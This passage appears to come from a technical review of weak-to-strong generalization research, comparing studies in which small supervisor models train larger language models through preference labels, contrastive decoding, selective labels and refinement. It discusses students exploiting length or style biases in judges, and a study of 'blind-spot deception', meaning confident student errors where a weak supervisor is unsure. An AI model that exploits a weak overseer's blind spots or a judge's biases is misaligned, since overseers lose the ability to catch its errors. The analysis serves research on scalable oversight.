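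The comparison is also flawed because Afzali and colleagues measured each student against its own starting point, and the starting points apparently differed, since one student had imitated the responses that people preferred and the other had imitated the supervisor's picks. If imitating the human picks gave a better start, DPO had less room to improve that student. They avoided this problem in another test by having a reward model directly compare the replies of two 7B students on chat and summary data. The student trained on weighted weak labels won more than half of the comparisons on all four datasets.

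GPT-4, as a second judge, gave the same order for the 14B student after DPO on three other datasets: 77.8% for human labels, 80.7% for weak labels and 83.1% for weighted weak labels. With IPO, another preference-training method, unweighted weak labels did worse than human labels (78.9% against 81.4%). Every figure comes from a single training run. Where Afzali and colleagues split their test data into three parts, the standard deviation between parts was often 2 to 4 points, so the 0.8-point gain from weighting on the Reddit data could be chance.

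### What the scoring model might reward

Judging by its name, SteamSHP learned from the same kind of Reddit votes as the supervisor, so the two models may share biases. Suppose people prefer the longer comment in 65% of pairs, and the supervisor learns to always choose the longer one. Its labels then match the human labels on 65% of pairs, about as often as the real supervisors' labels did on other datasets, but they favour the longer comment every time. A student trained on them therefore gets a more consistent signal to prefer length than one trained on human labels. If SteamSHP has learned the same rule, it will give the weakly trained student the higher score.

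The printed examples give some support for such a bias, but not for a simple one. In the summary data, one student's summary of a 60-word post was 62 words long. The reward model scored it 5.30, and the paper presents it as improved alignment, next to a 40-word summary from the model before DPO. In the chat data, however, another reward model gave 15.44 to a two-sentence answer about nature journals and −7.88 to a longer reply that only asked the user questions.

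Weighting by confidence comes closest to testing whether the supervisor's errors are concentrated where it is unsure. A 7B student trained on only the 30% of chat pairs with the highest confidence averaged 66.9%, compared with 60.8% when trained on all the weak labels and 60.4% when trained on human labels. In expansion theory's terms, the other 70% of pairs became uncovered, and the error rate α on the covered pairs should have fallen.

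A shared bias toward long responses would produce the same result even if α had not fallen, because a supervisor with this bias is most confident when the lengths differ most. Repeating the experiment on pairs of equal length would show how much of the benefit is independent of length. The supervisor can also be wrongly confident, as on a prompt about not paying taxes, where its choice had a weight of 0.9999 although people had chosen the other response and neither was useful.

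### When the student writes the pairs

Afzali and colleagues also tried labelling the student's own new replies. A 3B student generated two replies to a prompt, the supervisor picked one, and the student was updated immediately.

| Who picks the better reply | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, unweighted | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Weak supervisor, weighted | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Dedicated reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |

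On summaries, training with the weak supervisor made the student worse. The dedicated reward model also has 0.5 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference in results. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the change in data, since the supervisor had learned from a fixed set of responses and the student's new replies were unlike them. Reward models have the same problem when they are accurate on dataset responses but poor on a student's own.

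These results also count against the simplest version of the length explanation, at least for chat and summaries. If the supervisor and the judge had both simply rated longer replies higher, a student that writes its own pairs should have scored well, because it can make its replies longer whenever that helps.

### Amplifying what alignment changed

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), the weak model writes replies for the student to imitate, but the method alters how it writes them. It compares the weak model before preference training, $w_0$, with the same model afterwards, *w*, and gives each possible next token *t* the score

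$$\ln w(t)-(1-a)\ln w_0(t).$$

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary generation from the aligned weak model. Lower values of *a* favour tokens that became more likely during alignment. The researchers set *a* to 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, and excluded tokens less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one.

Suppose alignment lowered the probability of a vague opening from 0.6 to 0.5 and raised that of a useful one from 0.1 to 0.3. The vague opening is still more probable under the aligned model. With *a* at 0.5, however, the vague opening scores 0.5/√0.6 = 0.65 and the useful one scores 0.3/√0.1 = 0.95, so the method writes the useful one. Feng and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to reward the student's own solutions, whereas here the student imitates text that a smaller model wrote.

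After this imitation stage, the student writes its own reply to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the weak model's reply. The justification is that an imperfect imitator will, on average, score lower on the ratio of $w$ to $w_0$, which is the weak model's measure of quality. Whenever the stronger student has written the better reply, the pair has the wrong label, and the method cannot detect the error.

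The researchers tested the students on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 compares each reply with one from a GPT-4 model. Both report a raw win rate and one corrected for length or style.

| | AlpacaEval2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Qwen supervisor, after DPO | 29.4 | 34.9 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
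| 7B Qwen student, untrained | 32.3 | 30.2 | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| Student, ordinary weak replies | 33.0 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |
| Student, contrastive replies | 38.7 | 43.1 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Student, contrastive replies and DPO | 43.0 | 51.9 | 54.5 | 61.2 |
| 3B model, same method on itself | 35.9 | 43.3 | 49.2 | 53.5 |

With Qwen models, the untrained student beats its supervisor on AlpacaEval2 when the score controls for length, but trails it otherwise. The student's full gain is 21.7 points in raw win rate but only 10.7 with length control, which suggests that it learned to write longer replies. On Arena-Hard, style control reduces the gain from 21.1 to 16.2 points. With Llama models, length control reduces the AlpacaEval2 gain only from 13.1 to 10.2 points, and style control slightly increases the Arena-Hard gain, from 18.1 to 18.9. Length and style therefore explain part of the improvement,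 and more of it for Qwen than for Llama.

The researchers found that changing *a* had little effect on the length of the weak model's replies, but they didn't check this for the trained student, whose replies GPT-4 judged. Their tests with answer keys are more reassuring about side effects. After both stages, the students' scores on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, changed by less than one point each. Ordinary imitation of weak replies lowered the Qwen student's GSM8K score by about 5 points.

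Much of the gain comes from better data and doesn't require a stronger student. The same method raised the original 3B model from 13.8 to 35.9 on length-controlled AlpacaEval2, compared with 29.4 for ordinary DPO, and the 7B student ended only 7.1 points above the 3B model. There is also no ceiling to compare with; a natural one would be the 7B model trained directly with the 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked the 3B model's replies for its DPO stage. The preferences therefore came from a model larger than either the supervisor or the Qwen student.

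The method comes closest to testing whether a supervisor's flaws existed before its alignment, because flaws present in both *w* and $w_0$ largely cancel, as in Direct-OPD. A bias toward longer responses that the weak model learned from the 8B reward model would not cancel. The method would amplify it, and a judge with the same bias would count the result as an improvement.

### Deciding when to ignore the supervisor

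Afzali and colleagues rely on the supervisor when it is confident. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the choice depends instead on whether the student can already answer the question. A 14B student first answers questions from ARC, a science dataset with known answers, and a classifier learns to predict which ones it gets right. On the new task, the student trains on its own answer if the predicted probability of being right is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, after mixing in the labels of similar questions with a weight of 10%.

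All the tests used yes-or-no questions, so they needed no judge. With a 1.8B supervisor, the accuracies were as follows.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Weak training | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Blending with similar questions only | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| ARC training, no selection of labels | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
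| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The full method raised PGR from 0.45 to 0.71 on SciQ, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ and from 0.21 to 0.45 on CosmosQA. Training on ARC's correct answers alongside the weak labels alone produced about three quarters of the gain on SciQ and two thirds on BoolQ. Selectively ignoring the supervisor accounted for most of the gain only on CosmosQA.

The blending step comes closest to testing expansion, because it can correct a wrong label only if similar questions have better labels. On its own, it helped on two datasets and made no difference on the third.

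It is doubtful that the classifier would work for generated answers. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a question the student can answer above one the student can't, so guessing gives 50%. After training on ARC, the classifier reached 89% on SciQ but 48% on the GSM8K word problems. Training on GSM8K itself raised the latter to only 69%.

For open-ended replies, someone would also have to judge which of the student's practice replies were good. If the judge were biased toward long replies, the classifier would learn to recognise prompts that the student answers at length. The student would then ignore its supervisor on those prompts, even if its replies were no better.

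### Correcting the demonstrations

When the student's and the supervisor's replies are both flawed, choosing between them doesn't help, but a reply can be improved before the student imitates it. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Iterative label refinement matters more than preference optimization under weak supervision*. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists their method among those that update repeatedly.

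Refinement and preference training use feedback differently. Suppose a supervisor's reply about ant stings recommends the wrong ointment. Refinement replaces that text before the student trains on it, so the student never imitates the mistake. Preference training adds a comparison between replies afterwards, when the student may already have learned the mistake, and a weak supervisor may get the comparison wrong too. Comparing the two approaches comes closest to testing the assumption behind label refinement, that rewritten labels contain fewer of the supervisor's errors than the originals.

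A preference for length could make refinement look better than it is. If whoever compares the old and new replies favours the longer one, padding can build up over the rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's output. A final judge with the same preference would then score the padded replies highly.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, return to fixed pairs with human choices, so no judge scores new text. But the models they test can write replies, and they measure how probable each model finds the two responses. A model's confidence in the human choice is

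$$C=\sigma\big(\ell(\text{preferred})-\ell(\text{rejected})\big),$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. A value below 0.5 counts as an error.

Osooli and colleagues studied errors that the student makes confidently while the supervisor is unsure. Their main measure is the share of the student's errors for which the student's confidence in the preferred response is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. A student confidence below 0.25 means that the student gives tokens in the rejected response, on (geometric) average, more than three times the probability of those in the preferred one. The paper calls such cases "blind-spot deception", but the measure detects only confident errors, not intent.

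In their theory, bias and variance describe the rewards that a model assigns to the supervisor's possible responses to a prompt. The student's bias relative to the supervisor is the difference between their average rewards. Its variance is how much its rewards differ from one response to another. (In the Bregman theorem of Xu and colleagues, the variation is between training runs.) Writing *s* and *w* for the student's and supervisor's rewards, with bars for averages, the misfit for a prompt is

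$$(\bar s-\bar w)^2+\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(w)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,w).$$

The experiments used the confidence scores in place of rewards. The supervisor learned from human preferences, either by imitating the preferred responses or by reinforcement learning. The student then learned from the supervisor's choices in one of the same two ways. All the models were from the Llama family, and the datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

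| How supervisor → student learned | PKU: variance | PKU: blind-spot errors | HH: variance | HH: blind-spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation → imitation | 0.014 | 0.2% | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| Imitation → reinforcement | 0.016 | 1.9% | 0.041 | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement → imitation | 0.014 | 0.6% | 0.025 | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement → reinforcement | 0.088 | 45.7% | 0.050 | 7.3% |

The student's variance was the best predictor of blind-spot errors, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings, compared with 0.60 for the covariance between student and supervisor. Without the extreme case of 45.7%, the correlation for variance was still 0.89.

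Some of this relationship follows from the definitions. A student whose confidence always stays between 0.25 and 0.75 can't make a blind-spot error, however often it is wrong. A variance of 0.014 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12, so if the average is near 0.5, a confidence below 0.25 is more than two standard deviations away. Low variance therefore limits how often such errors can occur. It would be more informative to know whether variance predicts how often a student is wrong when it is confident. The relationship also has an exception in the HH-RLHF results, where the setting with the most blind-spot errors doesn't have the highest variance. Osooli and colleagues conclude that it also matters where the supervisor is unsure.

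Of the studies of text-writing models here, this one comes nearest to measuring misfit. It uses the bound

$$\text{student's risk}\le\big(\sqrt{\text{supervisor's risk}}+\sqrt{\text{misfit}}\big)^2,$$

where risk is the average squared error in the reward. If the supervisor's risk is 0.09 and the misfit is 0.04, the bound allows the student a risk of up to 0.25. The original misfit theorem would guarantee a risk of at most 0.05, but only with convexity and realizability. The new bound needs neither, so it can't guarantee a gain. Its value had a correlation of 0.83 with blind-spot errors, but the experiments don't test whether a larger misfit goes with a larger gain.

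Averaging over tokens stops long responses from losing merely because they have more tokens, but length can still affect the results through the labels. If the people who labelled the pairs favoured long, detailed replies, the measure counts a student as wrong for giving the shorter reply a higher probability, even when the shorter reply is better. Style can also affect the results, because a stock apology consists of very predictable words and gets a high average probability whatever the question was.
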